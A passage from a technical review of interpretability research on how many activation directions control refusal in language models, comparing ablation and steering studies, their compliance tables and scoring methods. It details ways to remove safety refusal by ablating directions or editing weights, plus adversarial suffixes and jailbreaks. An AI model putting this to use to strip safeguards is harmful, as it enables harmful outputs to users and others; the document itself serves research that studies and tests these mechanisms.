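An optimised direction could also work through a normally inactive pathway, as in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues. They suggest two checks for activation patching. The first is to split the direction into a part that can affect the output and a part that can't, then repeat the intervention using only the part that can. If the effect survives, it probably doesn't depend on an inactive pathway. The second is to measure how much the activations vary along each part on ordinary inputs. If they hardly vary along the part that can affect the output, the model normally makes little use of it.

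Wollschläger and colleagues tested their first independent direction in a different way, by optimising adversarial suffixes both to obtain an affirmative reply and to reduce the direction's presence in the activations. The suffixes greatly reduced it and made the model comply 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Text alone can therefore change the model's activations along this direction. But the reduction may not have caused the compliance, because the suffixes were also optimised for an affirmative reply. The result also doesn't show that the direction is active when the model refuses an ordinary harmful request.

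The training objective can exaggerate a direction's effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* examines learned directions in activation patching, where replacing a whole activation measures the network's own effect. To a first approximation, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the remaining parts push the output the opposite way. On a movie-review task, a direction trained with cross-entropy (the average of −log p) in Qwen2.5 0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the network's own effect instead removed most of the excess in the models tested.

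Two of the three terms in the refusal objective are also cross-entropy losses, which keep rewarding a stronger effect. The patching experiments show that a large effect is poor evidence of how much a model normally relies on a learned direction. They did not involve refusal or ablation, so they do not show that the published refusal directions are inflated.

Wollschläger and colleagues note two limits. They trained every direction on the same target texts, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and the search may have missed other regions of activation space that control refusal. The plateau at four dimensions in Gemma 2 2B could therefore reflect a failure of the search rather than the model's actual limit. Because the cone method depends on target texts, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* switched off Qwen3's thinking mode when repeating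 the method on that model, so that replies would start with words such as "I" or "Sure" that training could target.

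## How many directions must be removed or added to control refusal?

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for as many working directions as possible. To learn how few are enough, researchers ablate subspaces of one, two, three or more dimensions, or add vectors from them, and look for the size at which control over refusal stops improving. Two recent studies that did this got different results. Wang and colleagues found that one direction was enough to control safety refusal in two chat models. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model still refused most harmful prompts after removing one direction, but complied with most of them after removing three.

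### Upper and lower bounds

The control dimension is the dimension of the smallest subspace that passes both the ablation and the addition test, so any subspace that passes both sets an upper bound. If a three-dimensional subspace passes, the control dimension is at most three.

Finding one subspace that fails doesn't set a lower bound on the control dimension, because another subspace of the same size might work. To show that the control dimension is greater than three, a researcher would have to show that every three-dimensional subspace fails. Researchers can check every subspace in a model with two coordinates, like the one that refused whenever either exceeded 1. But a real activation has thousands of coordinates, so they can test only a few of the possible subspaces.

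A score that rises with the number of directions is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose that refusal depends on a single score w · x, as in the idealised model of the previous section, and that the rest of the activation has no component along the directions we remove. Ablating orthogonal directions v₁, …, vₖ, whose cosines with w are c₁, …, cₖ, then removes this share of the part that causes refusal:

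c₁² + … + cₖ²

With cosines of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the share removed is 49% after one direction, 74% after two and 90% after three. If the model stops refusing once 80% is gone, the sweep needs three directions, but only because the first was a poor estimate of w. Ablating w alone would have been enough.

Adding several directions at a single layer, with the same coefficients for every prompt, is equivalent to adding one fixed vector, so only ablation can show that controlling refusal requires more than one direction.

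### Steering dimensionality

Steering dimensionality is Wang and colleagues' name for the control dimension. To find it, they score addition and ablation for each subspace size k and look for a size t that meets two conditions:

- Improvement before t: S_add(k + 1) ≥ S_add(k) and S_abl(k + 1) ≥ S_abl(k), for 1 ≤ k < t.
- Saturation from t onwards: S_add(k) ≈ S_add(t) and S_abl(k) ≈ S_abl(t), for k ≥ t.

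A judge model reads every reply and makes two decisions. M is 1 if the reply is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and Q is 1 if the reply is coherent and 0 otherwise. The scores are averages over all replies:

S_add = average of M × Q

S_abl = average of (1 − M) × Q

The factor Q prevents nonsense from counting as success. Suppose ablating one direction leaves 30 refusals among 150 replies, and the other 120 are coherent answers. The score is 80%. Ablating three directions leaves only 10 refusals but turns 50 replies into nonsense, so only 90 are coherent answers and the score falls to 60%. The score can fall because the intervention has damaged the model, even as refusals become rarer.

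For addition, the first condition nearly follows from the method. If the larger subspace contains the smaller one, the experimenter can set the new coefficient to zero and get the old result back, so the best achievable score can't fall. Subspaces from PCA and SVD are nested, but those from k-means need not be. Ablation has no such coefficient, so removing another direction always changes the activation and can make control worse.

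The two conditions also don't determine t on their own. If t is 1, the first condition holds automatically because there is no smaller subspace. Any flat curve meets the second, even one that stays near zero at every size because the subspace is useless. The score at t must also be high, but Wang and colleagues set no threshold.

Each setting is tested on 50 prompts, with three replies sampled per prompt. A score of 90% has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points if all 150 replies are independent, and 4.2 points if the three replies to a prompt always agree. An extra direction that adds two or three points would therefore be hard to distinguish from one that adds nothing.

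### One direction for safety refusal

The two models were Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For safety refusal, the team paired 200 harmful prompts with 200 harmless ones and computed the difference between each pair's last-token activations. From these differences, they extracted subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions using PCA, SVD and k-means, with the k-means cluster centres as directions. With one cluster, k-means gives the ordinary difference in means.

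To test addition, they chose the layer and the coefficients on separate validation prompts, then tried to make the model refuse harmless queries. To test ablation, they removed the subspace in the middle third of the layers and gave the model harmful queries.

Adding one direction came close to the best addition score. Ablating one direction also suppressed refusal of harmful queries, even when the prompt explicitly told the model to decline them. Larger subspaces improved the results little, and ablating three or five directions made Qwen's replies less coherent. Since one direction was enough and control takes at least one, the control dimension is exactly one for these models and prompts.

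All three ways of building subspaces (PCA, k-means and SVD) gave effective control in Qwen, but Wang and colleagues name only k-means and SVD as effective in Llama. PCA subtracts the difference in means when it centres the data, so its components will largely miss that direction if the pairs vary little along it. This may have happened in Llama, and someone who had used only PCA might have concluded that one direction was not enough.

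### Refusal on instruction

Wang and colleagues ran the same sweep for what they call refusal in general contexts, which they test mainly by telling the model to refuse everything. They built this second contrast from replies instead of prompts. Another model wrote harmless queries, and they collected both refusals and helpful replies to each one. A judge model checked the replies, and they kept 200 pairs. They then appended each reply to its query and recorded the activation at the reply's last token.

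They tested ablation in four settings with 50 queries each:

1. harmful queries alone
2. harmful queries with an instruction to decline harmful requests
3. harmful queries with an instruction to refuse every request
4. harmless queries with an instruction to refuse every request

In Llama, control largely levelled off after three directions from k-means, but ablation remained ineffective in all four settings, even with five directions. In Qwen, ablation affected refusal but also made many replies incoherent. The subspace from the safety contrast did little to suppress refusal on instruction. The team concludes that a five-dimensional subspace is not enough and that refusal on instruction has a much richer geometry.

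The two contrasts differ in token position as well as in the reason for refusing. The safety contrast uses the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model has begun to answer, while the other contrast uses the activation after the reply is complete. That later activation may mostly reflect that the preceding text contains a refusal, not that the model is about to refuse. Because the reason and the position change together, the results can't show which of them matters. A cleaner test would record both contrasts at the end of the prompt, for example by giving the model the same harmless queries with and without the instruction to refuse.

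The five directions from the reply contrast may have failed because of how they were extracted. In Llama, one direction from the safety contrast is enough to suppress refusal of ordinary harmful queries like those in the first setting, but the five directions failed to do so. Their failure on instructed refusal therefore doesn't show that instructed refusal has more than five dimensions.

Ablating only the middle third of the layers could also contribute. An instruction to refuse everything remains in the prompt, so attention in the last third could draw on it again. Ablating at all layers would test this explanation.

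### Directions from a predictor's gradients

Winninger gets several directions from one predictor. He trains a non-linear function f to predict whether an activation x comes from a harmful or a harmless prompt, and then examines which changes in x alter the prediction. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector along which the prediction rises fastest at x. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives a matrix, the outer product, and averaging over n activations gives the average gradient outer product:

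G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

If v is a unit eigenvector of G, its eigenvalue is the average of (v · ∇f)². The prediction is therefore most sensitive to changes along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

The rank of G reflects how many linear scores the predictor uses. Suppose f depends on x only through r scores, which we can write as f(x) = h(Ux), where the r rows of U are the directions of the scores. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, give the resulting matrix as

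G = Uᵀ (average of ∇h∇hᵀ) U

The range of G lies within the span of the r score directions, so G has rank at most r. *TrIM* (2024), a paper on high-dimensional regression, gives the same bound. The rank equals r unless some combination of the scores has no effect on the prediction.

If f depends on a single score, then f(x) = g(w · x) and its gradient is g′(w · x)w. The gradient is always a multiple of w, so G is a multiple of wwᵀ and has rank one, however curved g is. In the three-coordinate model from the first section, the score was h₁ + h₂, so the gradient is a multiple of (1, 1, 0) for every request. The topic coordinate h₃, which accounted for most of the variance in PCA, doesn't appear in G.

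Rank two can arise when the prediction is the larger of two scores:

f(x) = max(a · x, b · x)

The gradient is a wherever the first score is larger and b wherever the second is. Let a and b be unit vectors with cosine c, and let each score be the larger one for half of the activations. Then

G = ½aaᵀ + ½bbᵀ

The eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. The rank is two unless a and b lie on the same line. The two-coordinate model that needed two directions removed is an example, since it refuses when the larger of its coordinates exceeds 1. If the scores were added instead of taking the larger one, the gradient would be a + b everywhere and the rank would be one.

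### How the predictor is trained

The training algorithm is the Recursive Feature Machine, which comes from *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied it to the activations of language models, in order to detect concepts and steer the models towards them. In Winninger's version, it works as follows:

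1. Record the activation at the last token of each prompt. The harmful prompts are in English, French, Chinese and Japanese, and each has a harmless counterpart with a similar topic and sentence structure.
2. Fit a predictor that scores a new activation by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training activations. The similarity of u and v is exp(−√((u − v)ᵀM(u − v))/L), where the matrix M determines how much each direction counts and L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
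3. Calculate the average gradient outer product of this predictor and use it to update M. Directions that influenced the prediction now count for more.
4. Repeat the last two steps several times, then take the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues.

Beaglehole and colleagues start with M as the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally at first. Winninger found this unstable, so he starts with a mixture of two matrices, one made from the weight vector of a linear probe and one from the ten largest principal components of the activations. He needs the second matrix because M would stay at rank one if it started from the probe alone.

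The same reasoning limits his method to eleven dimensions. The gradient of the similarity is a multiple of M(u − v), so every gradient lies in the space that M already spans. This space initially contains the probe's direction and ten principal components, and updates can shrink it but never extend it. Every direction the method returns is therefore a combination of the probe's direction and the ten directions along which activations vary most.

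The predictor's labels describe the prompt, not the model's reply, so it also learns to recognise harmful prompts. An intervention test is therefore still needed to show whether its directions control refusal.

### Compliance with one, three and five directions

Winninger tested the directions on Qwen2.5 7B and on four sizes of Qwen3, a family of models that reason in text before they answer. He edited the weights to remove the first direction completely and the others partially. For direction i, he removed the fraction μᵢ/μ₁ of the component along it, where μᵢ is the direction's eigenvalue. If the second eigenvalue is 30% of the first, for example, 70% of the component along the second direction remains.

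He compared the method with the difference in means, with cones found by gradient descent, and with a clustering method. The clustering method computes a difference in means for each topic and keeps the vectors that overlap least. The table gives compliance rates on HarmBench as percentages. Cells with three numbers give the rates for one, three and five directions.

| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | Cone | Topic clusters | Gradient outer product |
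|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 67, 72, 72 | 62, 74, 74 | 77, 75, 96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 76, 78, 79 | 75, 79, 79 | 73, 72, 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52, 56, 56 | 45, 63, 91 | 52, 83, 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 7 | 23, 28, 34 | 2, 22, 37 | 20, 62, 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | not tested | 0, 9, 12 | 6, 17, 19 |

In Qwen3 8B, one direction had little effect with any method. Three directions from the gradient outer product made the model comply with 62% of the prompts, and five made it comply with 73%. In Qwen3 14B, five directions made the model comply with only 19%. Winninger concludes that larger models need more than one direction and suggests that they encode complex behaviours in higher-dimensional subspaces.

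The number of directions needed depends on the compliance rate that counts as control. In Qwen3 4B, one direction is enough for a threshold of 50%, three for 80% and five for 90%. In Qwen3 8B, three are enough to pass 50%. Winninger writes that at least three are needed, but he didn't test two, and another method might find a better single direction.

He also describes the rise in compliance as monotonic, but two rows dip at three directions, from 77% to 75% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 73% to 72% in Qwen3 1.7B. The dips are smaller than the stated uncertainties and may be noise, but the jumps that follow, to 96% and 94%, are much larger. A researcher who stopped at three directions would have seen a flat curve in both models and concluded that control saturates at one direction. Wang and colleagues stopped at five, so their curves could in principle also rise with more directions.

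### What do the later directions do?

As a control, Winninger ablated one, three and five random directions. This didn't reduce refusal in most of the models, and in Qwen3 8B and 14B the refusal rate stayed the same with up to ten. But in Qwen3 1.7B the compliance rate rose from 22% to 45%, so some of the effect of ablation in that model probably isn't specific to refusal.

Random directions are a weak control here, as in Nakamura's experiment. Winninger's directions come largely from the ten principal components with the most variance, so removing them changes the activations far more than removing random directions does. A better control would ablate other combinations of those components, chosen without using the predictor.

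Two further tests suggest that the directions are not interchangeable. When Winninger kept the first direction and removed only the later ones, compliance fell considerably. He then added each of the five directions separately to the activations of Qwen3 8B on harmless prompts. The first induced refusal. The second did so for some prompts but soon made the model write nonsense. The third and fourth had almost no effect, and the fifth had none.

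A model that bases refusal on the larger of two scores could produce part of this pattern. If the directions for the two scores, a and b, have a cosine of 0.8, moving along the first eigenvector raises both scores by 0.95 per unit of length. Moving along the second raises one score by 0.32 and lowers the other by the same amount. Adding the second direction can still induce refusal, but it takes about three times the strength, and strong additions tend to damage the text.

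The single-score explanation also fits part of the evidence. If the first eigenvector is a poor estimate of w, the second can capture part of w that the first misses, and adding it should induce refusal weakly, as it did. The fourth and fifth directions are harder to explain this way. A direction that doesn't induce refusal probably has a small cosine with w, so ablating it should remove little of the refusal part. Yet compliance rose from 62% to 73% when Winninger removed these two as well. A few prompts may have been close to the threshold, or the edit may have removed an offset.

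Winninger says a mistake in his code might explain why ablation and addition gave different results. Either way, his results show one direction that can induce refusal and several others that make ablation more effective when removed along with it, rather than five directions that each control refusal.

### One direction in the same models

In other experiments, a single direction worked much better in the models where Winninger's failed. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, computed a difference in means for Qwen3 14B. Ablating that direction raised compliance with harmful prompts from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless prompts from 94% to 1%. The control dimension of Qwen3 14B is therefore one for those prompts, even though five of Winninger's directions reached only 19% in the same model.

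*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested the effect of ablating a single difference-in-means direction in Qwen3 8B on 487 prompts. Ablating a direction taken from the end of the prompt lowered the refusal rate from 60.0% to 8.5%, and ablating one taken from the reasoning text lowered it to 7.5%. The effect was weaker on 24 prompts that the model always refused. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), the average scores after the two ablations were 0.60 and 0.50, respectively. Performance on reasoning benchmarks also typically fell by a relative 5 to 30%, so the directions were not specific to refusal.

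Winninger's difference in means gave a compliance rate of only 7% in Qwen3 8B. Several differences could account for the gap:

- Yamaguchi and colleagues compared prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered, all from collections of harmful or borderline requests. Winninger compared harmful with harmless prompts.
- Both Yamaguchi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues chose the layer by how well ablation worked there. Winninger chose it by how accurately his predictor classified prompts, and an accurate classifier doesn't guarantee that ablation at that layer will have an effect.
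- The test prompts differed. Many of the 487 were borderline, and the unedited model already answered 40% of them.
- Winninger ran the models with weights rounded to four bits, which may have changed their behaviour or made the edits less precise.

No experiment has isolated any of these factors. But a method that fails to find a working direction in Qwen3 14B may also fail to find one in Qwen3 8B, so the low rates in the larger models are weak evidence that refusal takes up more dimensions as models grow.

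### Comparing the two sweeps

The sweeps by Wang and colleagues and by Winninger have no model in common, and they also differ in how they define success.

| | Wang and colleagues | Winninger |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 1.7B to 14B |
| Reasoning before the answer | no | yes, in Qwen3 |
| Source of the directions | differences within prompt pairs | gradients of a predictor |
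| Ablation | complete, in the middle third of the layers | complete for the first direction, partial for the others |
| Success after ablation | a coherent reply that is not a refusal | a reply that agrees and gives harmful information |

Model size alone can't explain the disagreement. Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have about the same number of parameters, yet one direction controlled refusal in Llama and had little effect in Qwen.

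Reasoning is a more plausible cause, because a model that writes a long text before answering has more opportunities to return to a refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful prompts that the model refused and steered it with a single difference-in-means direction. When they kept the reasoning the model had written without steering, it complied with 39 to 43% of the prompts, depending on where they had extracted the direction. With no reasoning, it complied with 70%, and when it wrote new reasoning under steering, it complied with 94%.

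The team then gave the model this new reasoning with the steering switched off, and it still complied with 48% of the prompts. Whether the model complies can therefore depend partly on text it has already written, as well as on the activations that the experimenter changes. Steering along the same direction looks nearly sufficient when the model can rewrite its reasoning, but insufficient when the old reasoning stays in place.

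This doesn't explain Winninger's low rates for the difference in means, because his edited models wrote new reasoning. It might explain his low rates for cones, because he trained those directions with Qwen3's thinking mode off, and they may do little against a refusal that comes after hundreds of words of reasoning. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 8B also reasoned in the experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, and the rate for Qwen2.5 7B, which doesn't reason first, rose from 77% to 96% in Winninger's sweep.

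The definition of success could explain that last rise. Suppose ablating one direction stops a model from declining, but many of its answers remain vague. Wang and colleagues would count the vague answers as successes, so their score would already be near its maximum. Winninger would count them as failures, so his compliance rate could still rise as he removed more directions. Applying both definitions to the same replies would test this explanation.

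Evidence for a true lower bound would have to come from a thorough search that fails to find a single direction that controls refusal. For Qwen3 8B, this would mean optimising a single direction while the model reasons, starting from many random points and from Yamaguchi and colleagues' difference in means. If the best single direction still did much worse than three directions on the same prompts, with the same judge and complete ablation in both cases, it would be reasonable to think that the model needs more than one.

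## How do the layer and the token position change the answer?

Any count of refusal dimensions applies only to the layers and token positions the researcher measured. Broadly, early layers represent the wording and topic of a request, middle layers represent whether the model will refuse it, and late layers represent the words the model is about to produce. These stages overlap, and their depth varies between models.

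### What each layer carries

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* trained linear classifiers at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B. Classifiers that identified a prompt's task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, were 80% accurate at the first layer and 99% accurate by layer 6. Prompts for the same task share a template, so the task can be identified from their wording alone. Classifiers that separated over-refused prompts from answered ones improved more gradually across layers and were most accurate in the middle layers.

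A third classifier separated over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests almost perfectly from the earliest layers. But the two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, so the classifier may have relied on differences in vocabulary. High accuracy at an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the model represents two kinds of refusal there.

Refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones were furthest apart at layers 11 and 17. The task clusters were most distinct at layer 12, so principal components from that part of the model will partly reflect differences between tasks. At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests, so about 17% of its squared length lay along that direction.

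In OLMo 2 1B, Labunets compared difference-in-means directions from all 16 layers, counted from zero. Ablating the directions from layers 7 to 10 removed the most refusals. Ablating those from earlier layers had almost no effect, and the effect shrank steadily in later layers. The stable rank doesn't follow this pattern, since it was about 1 to 3 at both layer 7 and layer 15. Labunets warns that a layer can have a relatively high stable rank even though its refusal direction barely affects behaviour, and that the reverse can also happen.

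Varying the refusal openings raised the stable rank mainly in the middle and late layers, as we would expect if the early layers mostly represent the request and the later ones prepare the reply. Whether the stable rank rises or falls between two layers also depends on which matrix we measure. The stable rank of the gradients was about twice as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, but for the activation changes after one small training step, the ratio of layer 7 to layer 15 averaged 0.83 across nine sets of prompts.

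The measured number of dimensions can thus vary within a single model. If Pan and colleagues had looked only at the last layer after supervised fine-tuning, they would have found an effective rank of 1 and missed the peak around layer 20.

### How studies choose a layer

Many studies choose the layer where a single direction works best. Arditi et al. and Piras et al. chose it by measuring the effect of ablation. Labunets instead used the earliest layer in the effective range, which left many later layers for studying how ranks change.

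*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* chose layer 11 by the gap between the average dot products of refused and answered prompts with the refusal direction. Ablating the direction from that layer lowered the refusal rate for harmful prompts from 68% to 20%. If r is the unit vector along the difference in means d, and the same prompts serve for both steps, the gap is

r · μ_H − r · μ_B = r · d = length of d

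The criterion therefore selects the layer with the longest difference in means, d. By the earlier bound, the uncentred stable rank stays close to 1 when d is long compared with the spread of the harmful activations. If the spread is similar at all layers, the layer with the longest d also has the lowest upper bound on its stable rank. Choosing a layer this way favours a low count of dimensions even before any intervention.

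Choosing the layer where ablating the best single direction raises compliance most can also favour a low count. Suppose that ablating one direction gives a compliance rate of 80% at one layer and 40% at another, and ablating three gives 85% at both. Someone who chooses the first layer will find that the two extra directions add only five percentage points, while at the second layer they would add 45.

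This is a reasonable way to estimate the control dimension, because one direction is enough if it works anywhere. But the result provides little information about how many directions carry refusal at other layers. The method can also put larger subspaces at a disadvantage, because the best layer for one direction may not be the best for three. It would be fairer to use validation prompts to choose the layer separately for each number of directions, and then measure compliance on new prompts.

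A layer and token position that yield a usable refusal direction can be hard to find. Wollschläger and colleagues applied Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure to Qwen2.5 7B and plotted the results for every combination of layer and token position. Only one combination produced a direction that induced refusal when added and had acceptably small side effects when ablated. Ablating that direction gave a compliance rate of 69.2%, so the evidence that one direction is enough in this model depends on having searched for the right layer and position.

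### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A chat prompt ends with fixed template tokens that close the user's message and open the model's reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Attention gives both positions access to the whole request, but the activations represent different things.

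Deleting the template tokens lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. This suggests that part of the computation that leads to refusal happens at those tokens, although the unfamiliar format could also have weakened refusal.

To find out what each token position represents, Zhao and colleagues computed one average activation for harmful requests the model refused and another for harmless requests it answered. They then took harmful requests the model answered and harmless requests it refused, and checked which average each activation was closer to by cosine similarity. At the last instruction token, these requests mostly grouped by harmfulness, while at the last template token they grouped by whether the model refused them. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers of Llama-3 and Qwen2,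 but only in later layers of Llama-2.

The team also checked the tokens in between and those just before the end of the instruction, but only the last instruction token grouped both mismatched cases by harmfulness in all three models.

They next computed a difference in means at each position, using largely the same prompts. They call the one from the last instruction token the harmfulness direction and the one from the last template token the refusal direction. In Llama-2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. In Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals.

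### Testing the two directions

Both directions can induce refusal, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which a change in perceived harm and a push towards refusal would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests changed answers to "No". Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests mostly left the answer at "No", and subtracting it from harmful requests did not make the model call them harmless.

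The results for the harmfulness direction are good evidence that it affects the model's assessment of harm. If it only encouraged refusal, adding it should have favoured "No", a typical refusal word. The results for the refusal direction are less conclusive, because adding it could raise the assessed harm but still leave the answer at "No" by encouraging refusal.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the directions to different tokens, adding the harmfulness direction only before the question but the refusal direction throughout the prompt. When they restricted the refusal direction to the instruction, it had almost no effect, perhaps because it works only at the kind of position it came from. The experiments therefore show that the directions have different effects, but not that the refusal direction has no effect on the model's assessment of harm. They call the work an existence proof, and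 they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### When positions add dimensions

Pooling the two positions can make harmfulness and refusal count as two "refusal dimensions". For example, two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.1 have squared singular values of 1.1 and 0.9, so their participation ratio is 4/(1.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.98, or almost exactly two dimensions. In a model like Llama-3, both the harmfulness and refusal directions would also pass the addition test.

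The harmfulness and refusal directions could still be two steps in one process. A model might measure harmfulness at the end of the instruction, copy the result to a refusal direction at the last template token, and refuse if that second value is high enough. Adding either direction at its own position would then induce refusal, and removing only the second would be enough to stop it. Refusal in this model would have one control dimension, even though the activations involve two directions.

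Some jailbreaks suggest that real models can separate these steps. Zhao and colleagues found prompts whose activations at the last instruction token stayed close to those of harmful requests, while their activations at the last template token moved towards those of requests the model answers. Persuasive rewordings sometimes changed the activations at the instruction token as well, so jailbreaks don't all work the same way.

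Pooling raw activations from the two token positions may also produce a principal component that represents position, because the activations differ between positions whatever the request. Subtracting each position's average activation on harmless requests removes this constant difference, but not the difference between the harmfulness and refusal directions.

The position also affects how much categories of harm seem to differ. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.60 with those for other categories. For the refusal directions, the average was 0.89. Suppose there were ten categories and every pair had the same cosine c. The largest squared singular value of the ten unit vectors would be 1 + 9c, and the other nine would each be 1 − c. Using the two measured averages for c gives these counts:

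| Count | Last instruction token (c = 0.60) | Last template token (c = 0.89) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Participation ratio | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Components for 90% | 8 | 1 |

Moving back a few tokens, from the last template token to the last instruction token, raises the last count from one to eight, with the same categories and formula. Part of this difference could be noise. The last instruction token varies between requests, while the last template token is always the same, so activations may vary more at the instruction token. That would lower the cosines between estimated directions. A split-half check at both positions would measure this noise.

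Noise is unlikely to explain everything, because the category directions also had different effects. Zhao and colleagues subtracted different harmfulness directions on requests from the hate, harassment and violence category. At the best layer, subtracting the category's own direction made Qwen2 answer "No" to the question about harm every time. The direction for political campaigning did so for 32% of the requests, and the average direction over all categories did so for 52%. But the direction for adult content also reached 100%, so not every category needs a separate direction. A high count at the end of the instruction may therefore reflect kinds of harm that the model treats similarly when it refuses.

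### Counting directions from several layers

Directions from different layers can also look like separate dimensions. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the difference in means changes by

dₗ₊₁ = dₗ + (average addition for harmful prompts − average addition for harmless prompts)

If every layer adds a vector of the same length, orthogonal to all the earlier ones, the difference after m layers is the sum of m such vectors. Its cosine with the difference after an earlier layer l is √(l/m), which is 0.71 for layers 2 and 4 and 0.94 for layers 14 and 16. The direction changes less in later layers because each new vector is small compared with the accumulated sum.

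Stacking the directions from 16 layers would give a matrix of rank 16, even if one direction were enough to control refusal at each layer. High cosine similarities between the directions from late layers are weak evidence that refusal is determined there, since addition in the residual stream can produce them on its own.

An informal comparison of seven small models, posted on a forum without peer review, found that the refusal direction was stable across layers in some models and changed in others. In Qwen 1.8B, the directions were similar from about layer 14 onwards, and ablating the best one gave a compliance rate of about 91%. Llama-3.1 8B had a large block of similar directions in its middle and late layers, but the most effective directions came from around layers 8 to 11. In Llama-3.2 1B, only nearby layers had similar directions, and ablating the best one gave a compliance rate of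 21%. Ablating four directions from layers 7 to 10 together raised this to 36%.

The experimenter concluded that refusal in Llama-3.2 1B occupies a low-rank subspace. That may be right, or the best difference in means may have been a poor estimate of a single effective direction. The test used 100 prompts and an automated judge, and the training prompts were synthetic. Even with four directions, the model didn't comply with most requests.

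Wollschläger and colleagues gained nothing by ablating differences in means from several layers, which fits the idea that these directions are successive versions of the same signal. But they tested this in Gemma 2 2B, where ablating one difference in means already gave a compliance rate of 78.6%, so additional ones had less room to help. The result may not hold for models like Llama-3.2 1B.

### Reasoning models

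In a reasoning model, hundreds of tokens can separate the prompt from the answer, so the last template token may come well before the final decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in Qwen3 8B, ablating directions from the end of the prompt was about as effective as ablating directions from the reasoning text. The two sets could be estimates of the same direction, or they could represent an early judgement and a later decision, as in the shorter prompts that Zhao and colleagues studied.

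Yang and colleagues' experiment also suggests that refusal depends partly on the reasoning the model writes out. Counting dimensions in the activations at one token position doesn't capture this effect.

Counting dimensions within the reasoning is harder because tokens at the same position can play different roles in different replies. The fiftieth token may be part of a restatement of the request in one reply and part of a judgement about harm in another. Averaging such tokens adds variance, which can make estimates of one direction look like several directions. Researchers could instead align the texts at the sentence where the decision to comply or refuse first appears, but they would have to identify that sentence reliably and leave out replies that never state a decision.

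## How does the way refusal is scored change the answer?

After ablation, a model given a harmful request may still refuse, or it may write nonsense, answer vaguely or comply. Researchers' estimate of the control dimension depends on which of these replies they count as success. Some search them for refusal phrases, and others use a classifier trained to recognise refusals. Stricter measures use a judge model to rate the harmful content of the answer or to reject incoherent text.

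### One hundred replies

Suppose an experimenter ablates one direction and collects 100 replies to harmful requests. Ninety contain no refusal phrase, 70 of those are coherent, and 45 of those 70 answer the request. The experimenter then ablates three directions and collects another 100 replies. The ablated directions count as controlling refusal if the success rate is at least 50%.

| Definition of success | One direction | Three directions | Smallest number that passes |
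|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 90 | 96 | 1 |
| No refusal phrase, and coherent | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| Answers the harmful request | 45 | 56 | 3 |

One direction is enough by the first two measures but not by the third. The 25 coherent replies that don't answer the request might be vague, change the subject or refuse in unusual words. If 10 of them are refusals, a perfect refusal classifier would report 80 successes, provided it counts nonsense as a non-refusal.

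The answer depends as much on the threshold as on the measure. One direction passes by all three measures at a threshold of 40%, but even three directions fail the strictest measure at 60%. Sampling error adds uncertainty, since a rate of 45% from 100 replies has a standard error of 5 percentage points and the true rate could easily be above 50%.

### Refusal phrases and refusal classifiers

Arditi and colleagues let each model write up to 512 tokens and counted the reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method misses refusals that use different wording and counts nonsense as non-refusal. It can also count a reply as a refusal when the model apologises and then complies. They therefore added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a classifier that labels replies as safe or unsafe.

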